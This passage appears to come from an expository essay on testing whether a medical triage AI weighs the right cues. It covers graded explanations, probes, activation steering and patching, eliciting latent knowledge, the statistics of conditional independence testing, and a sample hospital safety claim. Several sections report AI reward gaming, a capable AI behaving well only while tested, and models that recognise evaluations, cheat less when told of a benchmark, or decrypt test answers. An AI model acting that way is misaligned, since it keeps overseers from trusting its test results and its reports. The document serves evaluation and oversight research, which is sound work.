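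The same mechanism would apply to a model rewarded for listing the right considerations. Suppose a hospital trains its AI on explanations that doctors have graded, and the doctors give higher marks to explanations that mention blood thinners. The AI can earn those marks by mentioning blood thinners in every explanation, without changing how it makes decisions. Its reasoning would then look more like a doctor's, but the tester could no longer treat the mention as evidence that the drug influenced a decision, because it would appear either way.

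A safer approach is to reward explanations for being accurate about behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models so that their descriptions of themselves are consistent with what they do across many inputs. In the hospital, the AI would be rewarded for naming blood thinners only if a matched pair showed that they changed its decision. The tester would need to leave some cues out of this training to check that the AI had learned to report its influences in general, not just those it had been rewarded for reporting. The tester could also check the explanations against weights fitted to the AI's decisions, since a model in the credit study didn't necessarily use the bank's weights when told them.

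Jia and colleagues change how the model learns without changing its reward. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during training updates, which encourages the model to include the information it needs for the answer in its reasoning. On arithmetic with hints and on code repair, their methods made models more likely to disclose shortcuts. This approach avoids rewarding particular words, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning names a cue explicitly.

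### Reading a cue from internal states

Researchers can also bypass the model's words and examine its activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes a text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. To build one for blood thinners, a researcher would run the model on several hundred records, store the activations $a$ for each, and fit

$$P(\text{takes a blood thinner}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + c)}},$$

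where the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ are chosen to match the known answers. If the probe then works on new records, the activations contain information about the drug.

Detecting the drug with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In a simplified picture, the model's leaning towards admission is $r \cdot a$, where $a$ is the activations and $r$ describes how the decision depends on them. If taking the drug shifts the activations by $v$, it shifts the leaning by $r \cdot v$. A probe can detect the drug perfectly even when $r \cdot v$ is zero, because the researcher trained the probe to detect $v$, but no training made the decision depend on it. If $r \cdot v$ is negative, the drug shifts the decision in the wrong direction.

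Laubrock's study of whether models can tell human texts from AI ones includes real cases of both kinds. Six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The table gives the chance of ranking an AI text as more AI-like than a human one, where 50% is guessing. These percentages were converted from the study's sensitivity scores. The models' figures are for their own answers, before and after post-training.

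| Texts | Probe (median of all models) | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after | Gemma 3 12B before | Gemma 3 12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 83% | 32% | 29% | 40% | 28% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | 40% | 24% | 49% | 52% |
| Textbook summaries | 99.6% | 65% | 49% | 88% | 68% |

In most cells the probe is much more accurate than the model's answer, and several answers score clearly below 50%. The models were using properties of the text in the wrong direction. In the chats, for example, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages relied more on verbs. A general tendency to answer "human" couldn't cause the scores below 50%, because it would affect all the texts equally.

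Post-training lowered the models' sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons, but it doesn't always widen the gap between a model's answers and its internal states. When Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, probes of their internal states classified the statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Several models answered poorly before post-training and well after it.

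The high probe scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, reached about 89% on the chats and at least 99% on the other texts. The probe may therefore have shown little more than that the information was in the text, which is closer to access than to identification. Probes can also detect something other than what they were trained to find. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would follow a planted error, ignore it or correct it. The probes were 99.9% accurate at first, but the labels reflected the type of error planted as well as the model's behaviour. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

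### Changing internal states and watching the decision

To find out whether a decision depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state. Steering does this by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations. In the simplified picture, adding $kv$ changes the leaning by $k(r \cdot v)$, so a tester can see whether moving the activations toward those for a patient on blood thinners makes admission more likely. Activation patching uses a matched pair. The tester stores the activations from the version with the drug and inserts them at chosen points while the model processes the version without it. If the recommendation changes from discharge to admission, the inserted activations carried something that affects the decision.

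Laubrock used patching to find where post-training had changed the models' judgements. This meant replacing activations from one stage of a model's training with those from another, either at the words of the text or at the words after it, which contained the question. In two models that judged authorship, from the middle layers onwards, the change in the answers carried over only when Laubrock swapped the activations after the text. By that depth, the training stages differed mainly in how the later positions had picked up information about the text.

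Interventions can fail even when a probe succeeds. In 11,556 runs, Jia and Mu steered Gemma along the direction their probe had found, but couldn't change whether the model ignored, corrected or followed a planted error. At the strongest setting, steering along eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

An intervention can fail to change the decision even when the model uses the information, because the model may keep a second copy elsewhere in the network, just as a record can mention a drug in three places. A successful intervention can also mislead. A large enough push puts the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the decision may change only because the network has stopped working properly. Laubrock guarded against this by comparing each steering direction with 100 control directions and recording how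 often the altered activations stayed within the range seen for real texts. With the same precautions, a tester could use patching to learn where in the network a cue affects the decision. The original matched pair is still better evidence that the cue has any effect, since both versions are ordinary inputs.

### What the model knows and what a human would believe

Internal states would be most useful where the AI knows something that people can't check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a truthful answer in such a case. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Thieves could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know about the theft, while a person watching the camera would believe the diamond was safe.

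A straightforward solution is to train a reporter, a second system that reads the AI's internal states and answers questions in plain language. People would train it on cases where they know the answer, but this training could produce either of two very different reporters. A translator reports what the AI knows, while a human simulator reports what a person looking at the evidence would believe.

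In every case that people can check, the person's belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answer and get the same score. Holding back some cases for testing doesn't help, because people must be able to check those too. The reporters differ only where people would be wrong, and in those cases nobody can supply the right label.

Mistakes in the labels give the simulator an advantage in training. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and mislabel 100 of them because the evidence is misleading. The translator matches 9,900 labels, while the simulator matches all 10,000. Removing the 100 wrong labels would make their scores equal again, but that requires knowing which ones they are.

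Suppose an AI infers from a pattern in a patient's blood tests that she takes a blood thinner, although her record doesn't list one. A tester asks the reporter whether she takes the drug. The translator answers yes, but the simulator answers no because that is what a doctor reading the record would think. From the simulator's answer, the tester wrongly concludes that the AI missed the pattern.

Laubrock found a milder form of the problem, in which a model trained on correct labels from one setting failed in another. Training one model on 1,994 correctly labelled news texts improved its judgement of newspaper and textbook texts but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round. A feature associated with AI writing in the news had the opposite association in the chats. Testing on more news would not have revealed this. The researcher could check the chats, but with latent knowledge nobody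 can check the cases that matter.

One reply is to favour simpler reporters, on the grounds that simulating a person must be more complicated than reading off what the AI knows. This might work, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that it always would. The AI may represent the world in concepts so unlike ours that translating them is harder than simulating a person, and an AI trained on human writing may already contain a good model of what people believe.

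Another reply is to help people check more. Testers could use cases where the truth came out later, such as patients whose blood thinner appeared only in a pharmacy record, and see whether the reporter reported the drug when the doctors didn't know about it. This would catch a reporter that simulates a doctor who has only the chart, but not one that simulates a doctor who also has the pharmacy record. That second reporter would still fail on drugs that appear in neither.

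Researchers have also tried methods that don't need human answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a direction that behaves like truth, in that a statement and its negation get probabilities adding up to 1. But a person's beliefs can satisfy the same rule, so if the model also represents what people believe, the search may find those beliefs instead.

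Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, but one that usually works could still be valuable. The most encouraging evidence for such a method comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually recover the right answer from the models' activations. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the best method still closed about three-quarters of the gap between the untruthful answers and truthful ones. But these models had learned to make errors in response to a name, not to predict what a person would believe, so the experiment didn't test whether a probe can avoid becoming a human simulator.

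## How much confidence the tests can justify

Every test described so far uses a limited set of cases, but a hospital wants to know how the system will handle its next patients. How far a good result applies to those patients depends on how many cases the tester checked, how they chose them, and what has changed since.

### Counting passes

Suppose a tester draws 300 past patients at random, and reviewers find none for whom the AI overlooked something that should have changed its recommendation. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

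$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes all 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. Passing 3,000 cases without a failure lowers the limit to about 0.1%, while a single failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles, to 2% for 300 cases. The calculation also assumes that nobody has used these cases to improve the AI. If a team fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 cases until they all pass, it has shown only that the AI can handle those 300.

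The main weakness of random sampling is that it can miss rare cues. A cue that matters for one patient in 1,000 has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of being absent from 1,000 random cases. It has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 cases, but one appearance isn't enough to measure its influence. Collecting 50 cases with the cue would take a random sample of about 50,000.

Combinations are even harder to cover. The 45 yes-or-no cues in the human rights study can combine in $2^{45}$ ways, or about 35 trillion. At one case per second, testing them all would take more than a million years.

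### Cases built to contain a rare cue

The tester can also write cases that contain the rare cue. Suppose they write 300 in which the patient has an inherited bleeding disorder, and the AI handles all of them correctly. The tester can then be 95% confident that the AI fails on at most 1% of such patients. If one patient in 1,000 has such a disorder, this kind of failure affects at most one patient in 100,000. A random sample would need about 300,000 patients to support the same claim.

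But the 300 written cases test only for failures that someone thought of. A random sample puts a limit on how common other failures could be, as long as reviewers would recognise them. The written cases may also be too easy, because a tester would probably put the disorder in the patient's list of conditions, while in a real record it might appear only in a scanned letter from 2009.

The two results should therefore stay separate, because pooling 300 written cases with 3,000 random ones would produce a failure rate that doesn't apply to any actual group of patients.

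### Why no test can certify completeness in general

Reviewers who read the same record as the AI can't tell when the record lacks something. The pairing test's null hypothesis is that the record is complete, meaning that it contains everything the doctor knows about the outcome. The test expresses this as conditional independence: given what the AI receives, the doctor's decision adds no information about the outcome. The test can produce evidence against this hypothesis, but a negative result is not necessarily evidence for it.

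Shah and Peters (2019) proved a basic limit on this kind of testing in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Suppose the AI's inputs are continuous measurements, and a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time whenever completeness holds, whatever else is true of the data. Then its chance of detecting any real violation is also at most 5%, however many patients it uses, which is no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

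The tests can miss a dependence that lies in detail finer than any sample can resolve. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look strongly related and the third looks irrelevant, although it accounts for their whole relationship.

The same could happen with blood thinners. In one hospital, the doctors know who takes them, but the AI's inputs don't show it. In a second, contrived hospital, the thirtieth decimal place of each patient's haemoglobin reading encodes that fact. The AI's inputs are incomplete in the first hospital and complete in the second, but the data look the same. A test will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both, and in the second hospital every alarm is false. Limiting false alarms to 5% therefore limits detection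 in the first hospital to 5% too. Shah and Peters showed that every violation has a counterpart like this.

A textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, has a shorter proof. Imagine a pool of a billion patients, no two with the same inputs. Within the pool, the inputs identify the patient, so they determine both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Completeness therefore holds automatically, and a valid test must stay quiet at least 95% of the time on samples from the pool. But a sample of $n$ = 1,000 from a pool of $M$ patients looks just like 1,000 new patients unless someone is drawn twice, and the chance of that is at most

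$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 999}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05\%.$$

So the test can raise the alarm on new patients at most 5.05% of the time, even if the doctors have a lot of information that the AI lacks. A large enough pool brings this limit as close to 5% as we like.

This proof also shows why written records are no easier than blood tests. Text isn't continuous, but two patients almost never have the same forty pages of notes, so a record identifies its patient as well as a haemoglobin reading with unlimited decimal places would.

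Many common tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. In any given situation, their false alarm rate approaches 5% as the data grow, but no single sample size is large enough for every situation. The ordinary t-test, which checks whether an average is zero, has only this weaker guarantee, but with enough data it detects any average that isn't zero. Researchers had hoped that some test of conditional independence would have the same properties, and two papers claimed to have found one, but their proofs contained errors.

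*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proved that no such test exists. Any test with the weaker guarantee detects some real violations barely more than 5% of the time, even with unlimited data.

### Assumptions that make testing possible

These theorems don't undermine the evidence that emergency doctors knew more than the Glasgow-Blatchford score, because the theorems don't cover inputs that many patients share, such as the score's nine rounded inputs. However, the result about the doctors applies only to those rounded inputs.

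Grouping patients by a language model's own risk prediction, rounded to the nearest percent, avoids the theorems in the same way. The test is then whether the doctors' decisions add anything to that prediction. This is a narrower question than whether the record is complete, but it may be more useful to a hospital.

The tester could also avoid the theorem by knowing how likely the doctor is to admit each patient, given the AI's inputs. The tester could then simulate decisions by a doctor with no private information and compare them with the real ones. But nobody knows these probabilities for real doctors, and estimating them from data runs into the same problem. In an experiment that shows or hides a cue at random, the tester sets the probability that the cue is shown. The theorem therefore doesn't limit tests that measure the influence of a listed cue, but it still limits searches for unlisted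 ones.

A tester can also assume smoothness, meaning that patients with similar inputs have similar chances of admission and of an adverse outcome. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study tests that group similar cases and swap decisions within each group. They find that even tests using groups of two, which allow the fewest swaps, lose only limited statistical power if the assumption holds.

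For blood tests, smoothness is usually a reasonable assumption, since a tiny difference in a result rarely changes what a doctor does. It can fail at a cut-off. If a ward admits everyone with haemoglobin below 10, patients at 9.9 and 10.1 get different treatment despite nearly identical results. The assumption is much harder to defend for written records, because one word in forty pages, such as the name of a drug, can change the right decision.

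Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on prediction instead of matching. The tester predicts both the doctor's decision and the outcome from the AI's inputs, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each patient:

$$R_i = \big(h_i - f(x_i)\big)\big(y_i - g(x_i)\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if the doctor admitted the patient, $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had an adverse outcome, and $f(x_i)$ and $g(x_i)$ are the chances of admission and of an adverse outcome predicted from the patient's inputs. Suppose those chances are 60% and 30%. If the doctor admits the patient and she has an adverse outcome, the product is (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28. An average product well above zero across patients suggests that the doctors knew something the inputs don't include.

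The test works only if the predictions are accurate. If both predictions underestimate the effect of low haemoglobin, their errors will tend to go in the same direction, and the doctors will seem to have private information even if they have none. He and colleagues traced false alarms in a related group of tests to this kind of error, which is a more practical worry than hidden decimals. The test can also miss private information that improves decisions for some patients and worsens them for others, because the products of the errors may cancel out.

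The last option is to set a tolerance and ignore any dependence below it. Sutherland describes a test whose chance of raising the alarm, as the data grow without limit, approaches

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the dependence and $\delta$ is the tolerance. It always detects a dependence at or above the tolerance, and detects one half as strong 52.5% of the time. But there is no guarantee for any particular number of patients. The strength is also an average over all patients, so a cue that is decisive for one patient in 1,000 barely affects it. It therefore makes sense to set a separate tolerance for each known cue, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

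Even without these assumptions, an AI's error rate limits how much missing information could matter. If an AI predicts the outcome wrongly for 2% of patients, anything else the doctors know could improve its accuracy by at most two percentage points. This limit is useful only when the AI is already very accurate. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, with a cut-off of 7, was wrong for 21% of the bleeding patients, so private information could improve its accuracy by up to 21 percentage points.

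### When finding nothing is evidence

A search that finds no missing context is evidence of completeness only if it would probably have found something that was missing. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the record lacks something the doctors use. If their test would detect this 80% of the time and gives false alarms 5% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%.$$

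If the test would detect it only 10% of the time, the same negative result lowers the chance from 50% to 49%.

The tester can check the test by hiding a cue that is known to matter. For instance, they could remove pulse from the nine inputs and pair the patients on the other eight. The doctors saw each patient's pulse, so they now have information that the remaining inputs lack. If the test fails to detect this, its negative result on the full inputs is weak evidence that those inputs include everything the doctors used.

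*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies similar checks to a test for changes in a model's behaviour. The test should find no difference between two samples from the same unchanged model, and it should find one when a model has been altered by a known amount. When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

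Testers can check a search for unlisted context by planting unusual facts in some cases and counting how many the reviewers notice. If the reviewers notice 17 of 20, their catch rate is about 85%. But the testers had to think of those facts, and the frame problem suggests that real cases will include relevant facts that nobody would think of. The catch rate for those is probably lower.

### When the patients or the AI's powers change

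A test result applies to the case population it came from, and that population can change. Suppose an AI fails for 5% of patients who take blood thinners and 0.1% of those who don't. If 2% of patients take them, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If the hospital opens a heart clinic and the share rises to 30%, the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, even though the AI hasn't changed. A tester who recorded the two rates separately can calculate this increase in advance. But if a new drug is introduced, there may be no earlier cases to calculate from.

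The change is larger when the AI becomes more capable or gains new powers. Some AI safety researchers use the term "context disaster" for a system that behaves well during development and then causes harm in new circumstances. They point out that random sampling supports conclusions only about further cases from the same source. Once the AI faces different choices, testers need another reason to expect it to keep behaving well.

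An AI that behaves well in tests may behave badly later, for example if it gains new options. Suppose a hospital uses an AI whose objective is to shorten waiting times. While the AI can only recommend who goes home, it may serve patients well. If the hospital also lets it manage appointments, it could pursue the same objective by making appointments harder to book, which would shorten the waiting list but harm patients.

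A sufficiently capable AI might also behave well during testing because it expects this to help it achieve its own goals later. The value of a pass can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

If a safe system and an unsafe one would both pass every test, even 3,000 passes don't change the odds that the system is safe.

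The argument shows only that the earlier tests can't rule out bad behavior in new circumstances, not that the AI will behave badly. Doctors often apply trial results to patients who differ somewhat from those in the trial, usually with good reason. For an AI that only recommends admission or discharge, a changing mix of patients is probably the bigger concern. The argument gets stronger as the hospital gives the AI more control.

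### Updated models and changed settings

The model may change without the hospital knowing. Kaplan notes that providers update models without renaming them, and cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Changing a setting can matter just as much. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful training answers between copies. The table shows how often the copies gave harmful answers to new medical questions with reasoning on and off.

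| Harmful share of training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful answers, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |

The true figures are probably higher, because the model that scored the answers detected only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. A hospital that tested the 75% copy with reasoning on would have found almost no harmful answers. If it later switched reasoning off to save money, 42% of the answers to questions like these would have been harmful.

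Kaplan changed the model deliberately, and the study didn't measure how it used individual cues. Still, the results are a good reason to treat the reasoning setting as part of the system under test. A hospital should stay on one model version if the provider allows it, and otherwise rerun a standard set of cases regularly to detect updates.

### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models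 within a few months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores may overstate how often models recognise a test unprompted. But models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also from 2026, reports that probes of internal states could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence about whether it does. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers. Anthropic reported that recognising tests had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour.

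The effects may be larger in newer models. Anthropic's reviewers examined internal readings from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

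*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that it is hard to dismiss as chance.

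If a model takes more care when it suspects a test, a matched pair could overstate how much blood thinners influence its decisions on the ward. Some results are reassuring for this kind of test. In Gema and colleagues' experiments with planted preferences, 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. But that figure leaves out cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down, and GPT-6 Astra recognised the AISI replay too often to be included.

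A tester can repeat peralice's experiment with the cue they care about. They would tell the AI in a random half of sessions that the case is a test, and see whether this changes how much blood thinners influence its decision. If the influence rises from 20 points to 30, the ordinary test results may be too optimistic. If the announcement makes no difference, the AI may still have suspected a test in both halves.

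Another useful test is to run the AI on each new patient's record and hide its recommendation from everyone until the doctor has decided. Because the records are real and unedited, they contain fewer clues that the recommendation won't be used.

### A claim for the bleeding patients

The following is an example of a claim that a hospital could support with these methods. All the numbers in it are invented.

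The tester writes borderline cases based on real records and decides by coin toss which cues each case contains. Forty emergency doctors judge 30 cases each without seeing any AI output. The AI judges cases from the same design in 10,000 sessions. Each cue is present in about half the cases, so all 1,200 of the doctors' decisions can be used to test every cue. The 90% margin of error on the difference between the doctors and the AI is about 5 percentage points.

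The table gives influence in percentage points. The fourth column is the largest difference from the standard that is still consistent with the data.

| Cue | Standard | AI's influence | Largest plausible difference | Tolerance | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a blood thinner | 30 (doctors) | 26 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Low haemoglobin | 45 (doctors) | 48 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Lives alone | 12 (doctors) | 5 | 12 | 10 | Not shown |
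| Wants to go home | −25 to −5 (patient panel) | −12 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Type of insurance | 0 (hospital policy) | 1 | 3 | 5 | Yes |

The standard for the patient's wish to go home is a range because people disagree about how much weight it should get. Insurance is on the list because it should have no influence. The result for living alone doesn't prove that the AI gives it too little weight, but the hospital can't claim that the weight is right. The hospital could collect more data, or have a doctor review every recommendation to discharge someone who lives alone.

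The hospital could then make this claim:

- Case population: the claim covers adults who arrive at three named hospitals with bleeding from the stomach or gut. It applies to one version of the model, with fixed instructions and reasoning switched on.
- Listed cues: in borderline cases, the AI's use of blood thinners, haemoglobin, the patient's wish to go home and type of insurance is within the stated tolerances. The chance of wrongly passing any one cue is at most 5%. The claim doesn't cover living alone.
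- Overall failures: reviewers found no case among 600 random patients in which the AI overlooked something that should have changed its recommendation. They caught 80% of planted errors, so the failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.
- Rare cues: the AI made no mistakes in 300 written cases of inherited bleeding disorders, so its failure rate in cases like these is below 1%, with 95% confidence.
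- Unlisted context: in the last 300 mentions of cues in interviews with doctors, three were new, and the tester looked into each. Reviewers also found 17 of 20 planted facts. A pairing test, with patients matched on the AI's rounded risk prediction, found no sign that the doctors knew more. It had 160 pairs in which the doctors admitted only one patient and only one had an adverse outcome. If the doctors could pick the right patient in 60% of such pairs, the test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it.
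- Recognition of tests: telling the AI that a case was a test changed the influence of each cue by less than 3 points.

The claim lapses if the provider updates the model, or if the hospital changes the instructions, the reasoning setting or what the AI is allowed to do. It also lapses if the share of patients on blood thinners falls below 10% or rises above 25%, or if a new type of blood thinner comes into use. Even if none of this happens, the hospital repeats the random sample with new patients every six months.
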